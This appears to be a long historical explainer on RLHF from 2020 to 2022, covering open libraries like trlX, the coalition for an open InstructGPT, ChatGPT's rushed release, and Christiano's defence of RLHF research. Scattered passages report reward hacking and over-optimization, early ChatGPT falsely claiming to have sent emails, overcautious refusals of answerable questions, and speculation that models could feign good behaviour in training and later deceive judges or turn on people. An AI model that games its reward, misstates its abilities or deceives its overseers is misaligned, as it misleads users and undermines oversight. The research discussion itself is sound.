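On questions about recent news, judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date than OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in 82% of cases, but more sensible in only 43%. Shuster and colleagues call the OpenAI model InstructGPT, but OpenAI had trained it without reinforcement learning, so the result does little to show how BlenderBot 3 would have compared with an RLHF model.

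### Which systems were open?

The table compares these systems with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The access column describes each system at its launch or publication.

| System | Month in 2022 | Main human feedback | Reinforcement learning | Public access | Code, data or weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | January | Written answers, rankings | Yes, PPO | API, to models trained slightly differently | None |
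| LaMDA | January | Ratings, corrected replies | No | None | None |
| GopherCite | March | Ratings, comparisons | Yes, A2C | None | Data: rated sample answers |
| Anthropic's assistant | April | Comparisons | Yes, PPO | None | Data: preference comparisons |
| BlenderBot 3 | August | Corrected replies and search steps | No | Website, US adults only | Code, data and weights |
| Sparrow | September | Comparisons, verdicts on rules | Yes, A2C | None | Data: 200 rated conversations |
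| ChatGPT | November | Written answers, rankings | Yes, PPO | Website | None |

BlenderBot 3 was by far the most open of these systems, and it was not trained by RLHF. Meta advertised a 175-billion-parameter chatbot "complete with model weights", but the public could freely download only the versions with 3 and 30 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for access to the largest version.

The companies that used RLHF either kept their models to themselves or offered them only through an interface. This reflects company policy more than the method, since Google also withheld LaMDA, which was trained without RLHF. In the autumn of 2022, outside developers could download a large chatbot that had learned by imitation, as well as Anthropic's comparisons, but none of these companies offered the weights of an assistant trained with RLHF.

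## Open RLHF libraries and the plan for an open InstructGPT, 2020 to late 2022

By 2022, outside groups already had public access to some of what they needed to build their own InstructGPT. EleutherAI, a research collective, had released GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model with 20 billion parameters, and Anthropic had published its comparisons. Developers had also published PPO code, but they had written it for much smaller models. In October 2022, CarperAI, a new lab within EleutherAI, released a library for larger models and announced a coalition to train and publish an open counterpart to InstructGPT.

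### Four public codebases

The oldest code came from OpenAI. Ziegler and colleagues published the code for their research, which OpenAI presented in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). OpenAI did not keep the code up to date. In notes reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the company describes the code as an archive and warns that it may no longer work, because the files it depends on have moved from Google's cloud service to Microsoft's.

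In March 2020, the developer Leandro von Werra started TRL, short for Transformer Reinforcement Learning. Its PPO code largely follows the structure of Ziegler and colleagues' paper (von Werra, Belkada and colleagues, 2020, *TRL*). *trlX*, by CarperAI's developers Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), describes TRL as a new version of that work in PyTorch, a popular framework for neural networks. TRL used models from the library of Hugging Face, a company that also hosts models and data. One of TRL's main examples trained GPT-2 to write more positive text.

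Two more libraries appeared in October 2022: RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, and CarperAI's trlX.

| Codebase | Repository created | Algorithms | Size of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's code | September 2019 | PPO | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters |
| TRL | March 27, 2020 | PPO | GPT-2 at first |
| RL4LMs | August 18, 2022 | PPO, A2C, TRPO, NLPO | Tested up to 220 million parameters |
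| trlX | October 3, 2022 | PPO, ILQL | Up to 20 billion parameters, more from 2023 |

The exact dates come from Ecosyste.ms and show when developers created each repository, which may have been private at first. The RL4LMs paper, which links to the code, came out on October 3, the same day CarperAI created the trlX repository. Later that month, CarperAI wrote that it had released trlX "last week", so RL4LMs was probably public first, by a week or so.

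### What a library does in one training step

CarperAI's introduction to its library, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, includes a program that trains GPT-2 to write about cats. The user supplies the name of the model and a reward function, and the library handles the training. In this example, the reward function counts how often the word "cats" appears in a text.

It generates a batch of rollouts with the policy, passes them to the reward function, and runs the reference model on them to compute the KL penalty. It subtracts this penalty at every token and adds the reward function's score only at the last one. PPO then updates the policy and the value function. Havrilla and colleagues trained on each batch four times before discarding it and generating a new one with the updated policy.

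Users of early versions of TRL wrote part of this loop themselves. They generated a response with the model, scored it, and passed the prompt, response and score to TRL for a single PPO update. Von Werra and colleagues note that the score could be human feedback or another model's output. All of these libraries can run without human feedback. Training a model to mention cats, for example, is reinforcement learning but not RLHF.

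### RL4LMs and its benchmark

Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues built RL4LMs to test whether reinforcement learning was a practical way to train language models (*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, 2022). Other researchers had criticized the method as unstable, and nobody outside OpenAI could make a direct comparison with InstructGPT because its data was private.

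They therefore released a benchmark, GRUE, along with the library. Its seven tasks include continuing a film review positively, summarizing news, translating English into German and making small talk. Each task has one or more reward functions, most of them automatic measures such as overlap with human-written text. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained each model on one measure but judged it on several, including some for fluency, to catch models that had merely exploited their reward. They used a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 for the film reviews and a 220-million-parameter T5, another small language model, for everything else.

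They also proposed a new algorithm, natural language policy optimization (NLPO). An Atari game allows at most 18 actions at any moment, while GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, and the researchers suspected that this large number of choices was a main cause of instability. NLPO is a version of PPO that limits the policy to a shortlist of tokens. It uses an older copy of the policy, refreshed at intervals, to assign a probability to each possible next token. The shortlist contains just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to more than a threshold, such as 0.9. With that threshold, if the copy gives the top three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the policy has to pick one of those three.

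On film reviews, a classifier gave the original model's continuations an average score of 0.49 for positive sentiment. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 0.54, PPO to 0.60 and NLPO to 0.61. Without the KL penalty, PPO reached 0.84, but the text became much less natural. When both methods were applied after supervised fine-tuning, PPO scored slightly higher than NLPO. Across the benchmark, NLPO generally did better than PPO on automatic measures and in human judgments, which covered five tasks.

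The experiments also show why the standard recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. In two tasks, writing a sentence from a list of words and describing a table, the original T5 did so badly that reinforcement learning taught it mainly to repeat parts of the input. The KL penalty kept the policy close to a model that could not do the task. When Ramamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned T5 first and used the result as the reference model, the problem largely went away. A 220-million-parameter model trained this way with NLPO beat every model on the public leaderboard for the table task, including many with at least 3 billion parameters.

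In two tasks, however, adding PPO to supervised fine-tuning improved the automatic scores, but people gave better ratings to supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers thought the policy might have exploited its reward in ways the other measures missed.

Only one experiment trained a reward model on people's comparisons. Workers compared 417 pairs of sentences written from lists of words, and the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on their choices. In new comparisons, people chose the resulting policy's sentences over those of a policy trained on an automatic measure by 682 to 587, or 54% to 46%. This is a real but modest gain on a narrow task, and it is weak evidence about assistants.

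Some of the practical advice did not carry over to other projects either. RL4LMs reduces a token's credit for the final score by 5% for every token that follows it. Without this discount, film reviews written by models trained with PPO became much less natural. Ouyang and colleagues had trained InstructGPT without a discount, and Havrilla and colleagues later trained models without one in trlX.

### From a copy of TRL to trlX

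Louis Castricato, who led CarperAI, told its story in 2024 on Lambert's Interconnects podcast, in *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*. In 2021 he had tried to use PPO to train models that criticize and revise text, and found the software wasn't ready. He said TRL was then "an abandoned library that was very buggy", and added that he meant no criticism of von Werra.

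Castricato and Alex Havrilla forked TRL, making their own copy to add support for DeepSpeed, which spreads training over many GPUs. They meant to contribute their changes back to TRL, but decided that engineers at companies and labs would need a complete rewrite. They designed that rewrite, trlX, around EleutherAI's GPU cluster. The public record fits this account. According to Ecosyste.ms, GitHub does not list trlX as a fork, and CarperAI's introduction to trlX thanks von Werra for the library that "initially inspired this repo".

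Hugging Face later took over TRL. Its *TRL v1.0* (2026) says that the library started as a "research codebase" and grew through years of iteration, and does not mention a period of neglect. But Lambert, one of TRL's credited authors, said in the interview that Hugging Face was not maintaining the library when CarperAI copied it. TRL may not have been much of a Hugging Face project at that point, since Ecosyste.ms shows that it began in von Werra's personal account. CarperAI's tutorial *Implementing RLHF*, published by Weights & Biases, still links to it there.

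Havrilla and colleagues, including Castricato, are also milder in their paper, calling the early TRL a "smaller-scale library". In each account, TRL was a small research project not built for large models. Castricato recalled that it was "very buggy" but named no particular bugs. Hugging Face was still developing TRL in 2026, while CarperAI last changed the rival trlX in January 2024.

CarperAI designed trlX for companies with their own engineers and perhaps 1,000 GPUs. Castricato recalled that when ChatGPT brought a rush of newcomers, people asked for help with 400-million-parameter models while his team was training one a hundred times as large.

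### What broke beyond 20 billion parameters

Castricato said that most of CarperAI's technical problems came from running PPO on models with 70 to 100 billion parameters, which typically took about 100 GPUs. Memory explains part of that number. The four models together need 40 bytes per parameter, as counted earlier, so a 70-billion-parameter run needs 2,800 GB if all four are the same size. That would fill the memory of 35 of the largest A100 chips before they processed any text.

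Generating rollouts was a harder problem than memory. A GPU processes all the tokens of a finished text at once during training but generates them one at a time, which is why engineers use different software for the two jobs. Havrilla and colleagues found that generating rollouts could take up to ten times as long as a training pass, so trlX let users choose a larger batch size for generation than for training.

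Developers normally finish training a model before loading it into generation software. PPO keeps changing the model, so the generation software repeatedly needs new weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, every copy is 140 GB. CarperAI wanted to send the new weights over the network and replace the old ones in place, but Castricato doubted that either CarperAI or Nvidia, with its NeMo software for training large models, ever found an efficient way to do this.

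The code connecting generation and training was also written in Python, which is convenient but slow. Castricato roughly recalled that about 80% of the processing time was spent on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. His team considered rewriting that part in a faster language such as Rust. Lambert said that Anthropic and other companies with custom RLHF systems had planned from the start to generate text from a model that keeps changing, while open groups were adapting software meant only for training.

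CarperAI trained the value function alone for a while before letting the policy change. In RL4LMs, for instance, the value function starts as a copy of the language model with a new, random final layer, so its first predictions are worthless. If the policy learns from them, PPO may reward or punish tokens almost at random. Castricato remembered training the value function first as one of many tricks that PPO needed to work at all at that scale.

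### Saving memory on smaller models

For people with fewer GPUs, trlX offered a design with shared, frozen lower layers, which it borrowed from DeepMind's Sparrow. CarperAI called this a Hydra model. On a simple task of writing positive text, Havrilla and colleagues could freeze about half the layers in models of every size without lowering the best reward. This saved nearly 50% of the memory with larger models. Freezing all but two layers saved more memory but reduced the reward, especially in larger models.

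They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, LoRA trained only 0.03% as many and cut memory use to a third. Combining LoRA with frozen layers made RLHF possible for medium-sized models on a single consumer GPU. These savings were measured on an easy task, and harder tasks may need more trainable parameters.

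trlX was slow to support the largest models. Release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms list this support as "coming soon" in version 0.2, the library's first complete revision. Version 0.5 could run CarperAI's offline method through NeMo, but PPO support through NeMo came only in version 0.7, in 2023. Until then, the public library could run PPO only on models of up to about 20 billion parameters, though CarperAI was testing larger models itself.

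### ILQL, training without rollouts

The offline method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), learns from a fixed collection of texts with rewards attached, so it needs no rollouts during training. CarperAI's *Welcome to trlX's documentation!* credits the method to Snell and colleagues (2022). Like the MIT chatbots of 2019, ILQL estimates the future reward of each possible next token, called the token's Q-value, so it too risks overestimating the value of tokens that rarely appear in the data.

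ILQL deals with this by also learning V, the expected reward for the text so far. The loss for V penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so V settles near the Q-values of the better continuations in the data. ILQL then trains each Q-value to match the immediate reward plus V at the next position. Neither step searches all possible tokens for the highest Q-value, so a large overestimate for an unseen token does less damage.

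When the model writes, it multiplies each token's original probability by

e^(k(Q − V))

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The constant k sets how strongly the estimates steer the model. Suppose a token has a probability of 20% and its Q-value is 1 higher than V, while every other token's Q-value equals V. If k is 1, the token's probability rises to about 40%.

Havrilla and colleagues gave each preferred text a reward of 1 and each rejected text a reward of −1, so ILQL did not need a reward model. To their surprise, this worked better than using a reward model's scores. They suggested this was because a reward model adds noise when it scores the rejected reply higher. Their best reward model for dialogue picked the preferred reply in 72% of test pairs. In a speed test on Anthropic's helpfulness data, ILQL brought a 20-billion-parameter model to its best reward in 156 minutes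 on 32 GPUs.

### Repeating the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments

Havrilla and colleagues tested PPO and ILQL on OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. They released the trained models and called these the first known open-source replications of several well-known RLHF models.

In the summary task, people preferred summaries from the two largest PPO models to those from supervised models of the same size more than 70% of the time. ILQL did slightly worse. Its summaries were shorter than the supervised model's, but people still often preferred them because they covered the key points better. In dialogue, PPO and ILQL each won at least 60% of comparisons with supervised models at every size, from 160 million parameters up.

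Havrilla and colleagues describe their win rates as comparable to those of the original studies, but the baselines were different. Their summarization chart includes OpenAI's win rate against human-written summaries, while they compared their own models with supervised models. The results show that the open software could produce the same kind of improvement, but not that the models matched OpenAI's. The dialogue training was not purely a replication either, since some of the prompts came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

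PPO was also less robust than ILQL. It needed batches of at least 128 samples, and the researchers had to stop training early because the policy would otherwise over-optimize the reward model.

Their most interesting result concerns the alignment tax, the loss in benchmark scores that OpenAI had seen and that Anthropic had not seen in its large models. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, and Anthropic did not. Havrilla and colleagues tried PPO both ways. For GPT-NeoX-20B, the percentages of correct answers on two of the tests were:

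| Version | LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | TriviaQA, factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.0 | 25.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.5 | 4.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 52.9 | 3.7 |
| PPO alone | 61.8 | 22.7 |
| ILQL | 70.9 | 25.1 |

The researchers concluded that the tax comes mainly from supervised fine-tuning. This would help explain why the two companies got different results, and it fits the TriviaQA scores well. But PPO alone also lowered the model's LAMBADA score by 10 points. The supervised training used the preferred replies from Anthropic's dataset, which are chat messages of uneven quality, so better examples might have lowered scores less. Developers also couldn't skip that stage, because PPO alone worked only for the two largest models.

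### The coalition for an open InstructGPT

Besides developing software, CarperAI planned to train a large language model to follow instructions and release it openly, working with partners. It announced this in October 2022, hoping to do for such models what Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, had done for pictures. TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models* reported the plan two days after Stability AI announced that it had raised $101 million.

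Under the plan, EleutherAI and Multi, a business automation startup, would train the model. Scale AI, which had provided labelers to OpenAI, and Humanloop, which specialized in adapting language models, would help collect human feedback. Hugging Face would host the result and help with demonstrations and evaluation. CarperAI also looked for volunteers, according to The Decoder's *CarperAI wants to bring a more secure open source alternative to GPT-3*.

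Humanloop's co-founder Raza Habib wrote, in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, that the model would have 70 billion parameters and that CarperAI would train it from scratch on Stability AI's supercomputer. CarperAI did not state a size, but both organizations promised a "chinchilla-optimal" model. The term refers to DeepMind's finding that, for a given amount of computing, a model should train on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens in this case. The coalition planned to build a base model more than three times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B and then run PPO on it, at a scale where the open software did not yet work well.

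The announcements also differ about which organization CarperAI belonged to. CarperAI called itself the newest lab within EleutherAI, while Habib called it a subsidiary of Stability AI. Castricato's account suggests that it was moving from one to the other. He said that CarperAI grew out of work on EleutherAI's cluster and joined Stability AI shortly afterwards. He became head of language models there (Castricato 2023, *trlX*, talk summary) and returned to EleutherAI in the summer of 2023.

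### The claims to be first

CarperAI called trlX the first public implementation of RLHF "that can be used to train models with billions of parameters". The claim depends on the size qualification, because OpenAI's code was three years older than trlX and TRL was more than two years older. With that qualification, it is plausible. OpenAI and the Allen Institute had tested their code on policies with fewer than a billion parameters, while trlX's early release notes mention settings for GPT-J, which has 6 billion. But the claim describes what the software could train, and CarperAI did not publish detailed results until December 2023.

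The coalition's other claim was about a model that did not exist yet. CarperAI called the project "the first attempt to create an open model trained with RLHF", and Habib wrote that the result would be the first open-source language model trained this way. Taken literally, both were wrong, because OpenAI had released a 1.3-billion-parameter summarization model trained with RLHF in 2020. The claim makes more sense for a large, general instruction-following model, which the coalition had in mind. CarperAI also made the plan sound like a release by writing in its summary that the model "was trained" with RLHF, then explaining below who would train it.

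Neither announcement gave a release date. The models that Havrilla and colleagues released in 2023 all had 20 billion parameters or fewer and started from existing base models, so the 70-billion-parameter model was not among them. The coalition had probably not finished it as planned by then, though the partners had not necessarily given up.

The engineering problems are one likely reason for a delay. trlX gained PPO support for models of that size only in 2023, and even then Castricato knew of no efficient way to keep sending new weights to the generation software. Training a base model from scratch also became less necessary after February 2023, when Meta introduced its LLaMA models, which had up to 65 billion parameters. CarperAI added LLaMA support to trlX before it added PPO support for the largest models. That April, it released StableVicuna, a much smaller chatbot based on LLaMA.

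## Why ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and whether RLHF sped up the race

While CarperAI and its partners were still planning an open model, OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free website. Willison (2025) recalls that a million people signed up in the first five days. OpenAI had worked on the chatbot for most of that year but decided only about two weeks beforehand to release it. ChatGPT's success also started an argument about the research behind it. Some of the people who developed RLHF had wanted to make advanced AI safer, and critics accused them of hastening a commercial race.

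### How OpenAI trained it

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. OpenAI trained both with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

Trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted its InstructGPT data into dialogue format, mixed it with the new conversations, and used supervised learning to fine-tune a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Trainers also talked to the chatbot, and OpenAI picked some of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them. It trained reward models on the rankings, improved the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times.

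Anthropic's workers had chosen between two replies at every turn and continued from the one they picked. OpenAI took its messages from existing conversations, so the rankings did not affect how the conversation continued. One ranking could also supply several comparisons. The announcement gives no figures for the number of conversations or rankings, or for the size of the model. Its credits include people from several earlier projects, among them Jacob Hilton from WebGPT, Long Ouyang from InstructGPT and Jacob Menick, who had led the work on GopherCite at DeepMind.

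OpenAI warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and explained why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Training it to imitate human-written answers could also mislead it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned rather than what the trainer knows. A model that learns to reproduce facts missing from its pretraining may also learn to make unsupported claims.

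ChatGPT was also wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive, along with over-optimization, which Stiennon and Gao had studied at OpenAI.

One example in the announcement shows an improvement over InstructGPT. When asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then imagined how he might have reacted to the visit. OpenAI chose the example, so it does not show how often ChatGPT caught false premises, but accepting them was a known weakness of InstructGPT.

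### A chat project in GPT-4's shadow

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO paper, led the creation of ChatGPT. In Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman traces the project to WebGPT, which answered one question at a time. After the first version, it was clear to him that the next one should be conversational, because people usually want to ask a follow-up question and the model should sometimes ask what an ambiguous question means.

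Google already had chatbots such as LaMDA, but Schulman saw them as mainly for fun. They could take on a persona, but they could not help him reorganize his code. His team built its assistant on GPT-3.5 and soon found it was good at programming. The assistant could also browse the web, like WebGPT, but the team came to see browsing as less important because the model already knew so much. Friends and family tried the assistant for a while, and the team considered a public release.

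GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was still for the instruction-following models it supplied to customers, and that effort produced the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. They sometimes gave amazing answers, but they also made things up and produced some "pretty unhinged outputs". Everyone was excited about them, and Schulman says people forgot about chat for a while. His team kept working on chat and eventually combined the chat data with the instruction data.

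Schulman thinks dialogue is easier to label than instructions. OpenAI had in effect been asking labelers to judge how well a model completed a text "in a nice or helpful way", a task he considers poorly defined for both the labeler and the model. In a chat, people have an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave. He says models trained on chat data therefore had a more coherent personality and behaved sensibly in a wider range of situations.

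He gives the example of early versions of ChatGPT, which would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. The team added only about 30 conversations, as he remembers it, in which the assistant explained that it could not do such things. The model then stopped claiming many other abilities too, including ones the examples did not mention.

It is unclear from published figures whether Schulman is right that dialogue is easier to label. Agreement was lower on Anthropic's dialogue data (63%) than on InstructGPT's instruction data (73%), but the two companies measured agreement differently, and Anthropic's workers had much looser guidelines. A fair test would have the same labelers judge the same requests in both formats. Schulman's claim also covers the example conversations that trainers write, for which there are no agreement rates.

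### Two weeks in November

In mid-November 2022, an OpenAI executive told staff to release a chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" within two weeks. The New York Times reported this in February 2023, in a column reprinted by Khaleej Times. Some employees were confused, because the plan had been to release GPT-4 in early 2023 with a few chatbots that let people try it. The company decided to "dust off and update" an unreleased chatbot instead, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later.

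Accounts of the reasons differ. Willison quotes a Forbes article, also from February 2023, reporting that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that fall to work on more specialized products. Reuters gave a third version in June 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, in a story carried by Daily Sabah.

| Account | Plan before mid-November | Reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, in Khaleej Times | Release GPT-4 in early 2023, with a few chatbots | Fear that rivals would launch chatbots first; wish for feedback to improve GPT-4 |
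| Forbes, quoted by Willison | Shelve the chatbot in favor of specialized products | Those products did not catch on inside OpenAI; tools like Stable Diffusion had made AI take off |
| Reuters, in Daily Sabah | Possibly launch a chat assistant in March 2023, with GPT-4 | Rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot |

These reasons are compatible, since OpenAI could have gone back to its chatbot both because its specialized products had disappointed it and because it heard that a rival had a chatbot. Fear of competition is the best supported reason, because it appears in reports published more than three years apart. The New York Times mentions only "rival companies", while Reuters names Anthropic and says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the order. The people who spoke to Reuters did so at a time when the two companies were competing for customers and investors, which may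 have made Anthropic seem more important in hindsight. But Anthropic was an obvious rival to worry about in 2022 too, since former OpenAI colleagues had founded it and it had published its RLHF method that April.

Altman's order brought forward the release of a chatbot that was largely finished. The base model was about ten months old, Schulman's team had been training the assistant for most of the year, and people outside the company had already used it. Reuters also writes that Altman told staff to "develop" a chatbot as quickly as possible, which could suggest that OpenAI built ChatGPT in two weeks. One of Reuters' sources remembered the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks", which fits the other accounts better.

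OpenAI's modest expectations probably made a quick release easier. Some employees doubted that the public would care about a chatbot built on an old model. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn another system, Galactica, after three days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." Altman announced ChatGPT as an early demo with many limitations. Schulman expected it to gain a following, but not such a large one.

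Two months later, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, according to the New York Times. Google had declared a "code red" and was speeding up its AI products, Microsoft had agreed to a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, and the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a similar chatbot for March.

### Why Anthropic held Claude back

The rumors that reportedly alarmed Altman were about a chatbot that Anthropic had already decided not to release. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, describes the decision. In the summer of 2022, the company had about 50 employees and had just finished training Claude, which was far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had seen. Amodei knew that releasing it could make Anthropic rich and famous, but he feared that it would also set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he chose to keep testing Claude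 internally.

Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes the same worry among employees discussing on Slack whether to release Claude. They worried that if the public liked it, other companies would rush to release their own chatbots, and nobody would spend much time testing the second or third one.

Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision "was the right thing to do", but that it was "not totally clear-cut". By then the race had begun anyway, and the delay had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, he said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, and that "probably the world gained a few months".

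Whether the world gained those months depends on the comparison. If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, and Claude had been as popular as ChatGPT, the race would have begun about three months earlier. By that comparison, Amodei's estimate is reasonable. But if Anthropic had never built a chatbot, OpenAI might have waited until it released GPT-4 in March 2023, assuming Reuters is right about the rumors and the earlier plan. In that case, Claude's existence brought the race forward by three or four months, even though almost nobody outside Anthropic could use it.

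Withholding a model therefore slows a race only to the extent that rivals do not find out about it. A rumor speeds up a race less than a launch does, because it reaches a few executives rather than investors and millions of users. OpenAI launched its model, so it bears more of the responsibility than Anthropic for what followed. But the episode supports the critics in Perrigo's article who say that Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure by building frontier models at all, whatever safety research it does with them.

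Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic had much less reason to wait. According to Singh, companies including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had been testing Claude for months when Anthropic formally introduced it in March 2023. Amodei compared his choice in 2022 to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly but both would do better if they cooperated. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the incentives so that companies would no longer face it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI, doubted that voluntary promises would be enough. He warned that companies could easily abandon them for profit, and said governments should set the limits.

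Anthropic's position in 2026 suggests that it does not expect to repeat the experiment alone. In September, after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, the company was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). In October it filed to sell shares to the public, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. But after closely reading the relevant parts, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

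### Christiano's case for RLHF research

The argument over RLHF is about the earlier decision to develop it at all. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper with the backflip, defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch. His defense starts with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. He thinks the simplest plausible approach is to have people, perhaps with help from AI, judge a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the system to act in ways they judge well.

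Christiano expected simple versions of training AI on human judgments to run into trouble. Consequences are hard to judge, and a system might behave well in training and then turn on people too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted researchers to work on these problems, but before 2017, most of those he talked to thought the method was impractical because human judgments were expensive, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He developed RLHF partly to show that it did work.

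Christiano considered using artificial feedback from a program, which would have been enough to show that a model could learn from a practical number of judgments. Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. A prototype with language models followed in mid-2017, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which completed the work on GPT-2 in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind. By the time Christiano left in early 2021, members of the team had begun to apply the method to OpenAI's products.

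Christiano argues that this work was valuable partly because researchers find it hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before they have basic solutions. He also argues that it is hard to persuade anyone that RLHF will fail in some subtle way if nobody has built it, or if existing models still misbehave in cruder ways. Once RLHF exists, researchers can look for failures instead of only arguing about them. He adds that more ambitious proposals need the same machinery. Debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges which is right, also requires a model to learn from a small number of expensive judgments.

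He then answers the objection that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replies mainly that RLHF made little commercial difference, because imitation worked nearly as well and other tricks could fix many obvious problems. He argues that RLHF would become more important with time, but by then other people would develop it anyway. He also thinks it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes will hurt more and the public will resist new ones.

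Christiano thinks even a successful delay would have a drawback. If people underestimate AI systems, they spend little on them. When they discover their mistake, spending can rise quickly and change comes more suddenly. He expects most useful safety research to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he would rather AI progress reach that point gradually than in a late rush.

Other critics worry that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad, and some bad behavior looks fine. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or have weak judges supervise a model while stronger ones check the results. Such experiments can show how a model learns to mislead its judges. He also doubts that leaving superficial problems in place would force companies to look for deeper solutions, and thinks they would more likely use RLHF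 later or some cruder fix.

The objection he takes most seriously is that the whole approach cannot work. He concedes that if this is true, most of the benefits he claims for RLHF would not be real. But he considers it an open question whether models will learn to feign good behavior despite simple precautions. He thinks existing arguments make this plausible but don't justify being 90% confident rather than 50%. He also says that improving RLHF is not automatically good for safety, and that each project needs its own justification.

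### Was RLHF what made ChatGPT succeed?

The longest exchange in the replies to the post is with a critic whom Christiano calls Oliver. Oliver was baffled that Christiano called RLHF commercially unimportant so soon after the release of ChatGPT, which in Oliver's view differed from GPT-3 in little besides RLHF. He had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. He also pointed to a tension between two things RLHF's developers had told him, that their work might not happen without them and that others would have done it anyway.

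ChatGPT differed from the original GPT-3 in more than RLHF, contrary to Oliver's claim. It used GPT-3.5, a considerably better base model, and OpenAI had added dialogue data and a free website. Christiano thought these changes mattered more than reinforcement learning. The public had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, and ChatGPT let anyone see it. He believed that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that without either model, GPT-4 would have shown people the same progress.

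As evidence, Christiano cited the real but modest differences he had seen between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with it. Another commenter had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002, found its dialogue unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better from the first day. A third found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying to use. As in the debate over mode collapse, comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

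OpenAI's published results give less support to the claim that imitation works "nearly as well". About 73% of the time, labelers preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only to imitate written answers. Users would probably notice a difference that large. But these comparisons don't measure how many people would have used the weaker model if it had been the only free chatbot of its kind.

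Schulman's answer to a related question is probably the best evidence from someone who worked on ChatGPT. Patel asked whether anyone could have made it with the fine-tuning service OpenAI offered to customers. Schulman did not remember which models were available, but said that with GPT-3.5 one could have made something "decently close". Developers would not have needed reinforcement learning, but they would have needed several rounds of supervised fine-tuning in which people edited the model's own outputs, because a model has trouble matching examples that people write from scratch. He called this "a bit more like RL". He also said that text-davinci-003 in a chat window would have come fairly close, though it was worse with facts and at recognizing its limits.

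This supports Christiano's view that PPO was not essential, but it also supports Oliver on human feedback, because Schulman's alternative still requires people to respond repeatedly to a model's outputs. Part of the dispute is about what counts as reinforcement learning. Some commenters under Christiano's post included supervised training on a model's highest-rated outputs, and others objected. Under the broad definition, text-davinci-002 was also an RLHF model, so comparing the two models does not show what could be done without RLHF.

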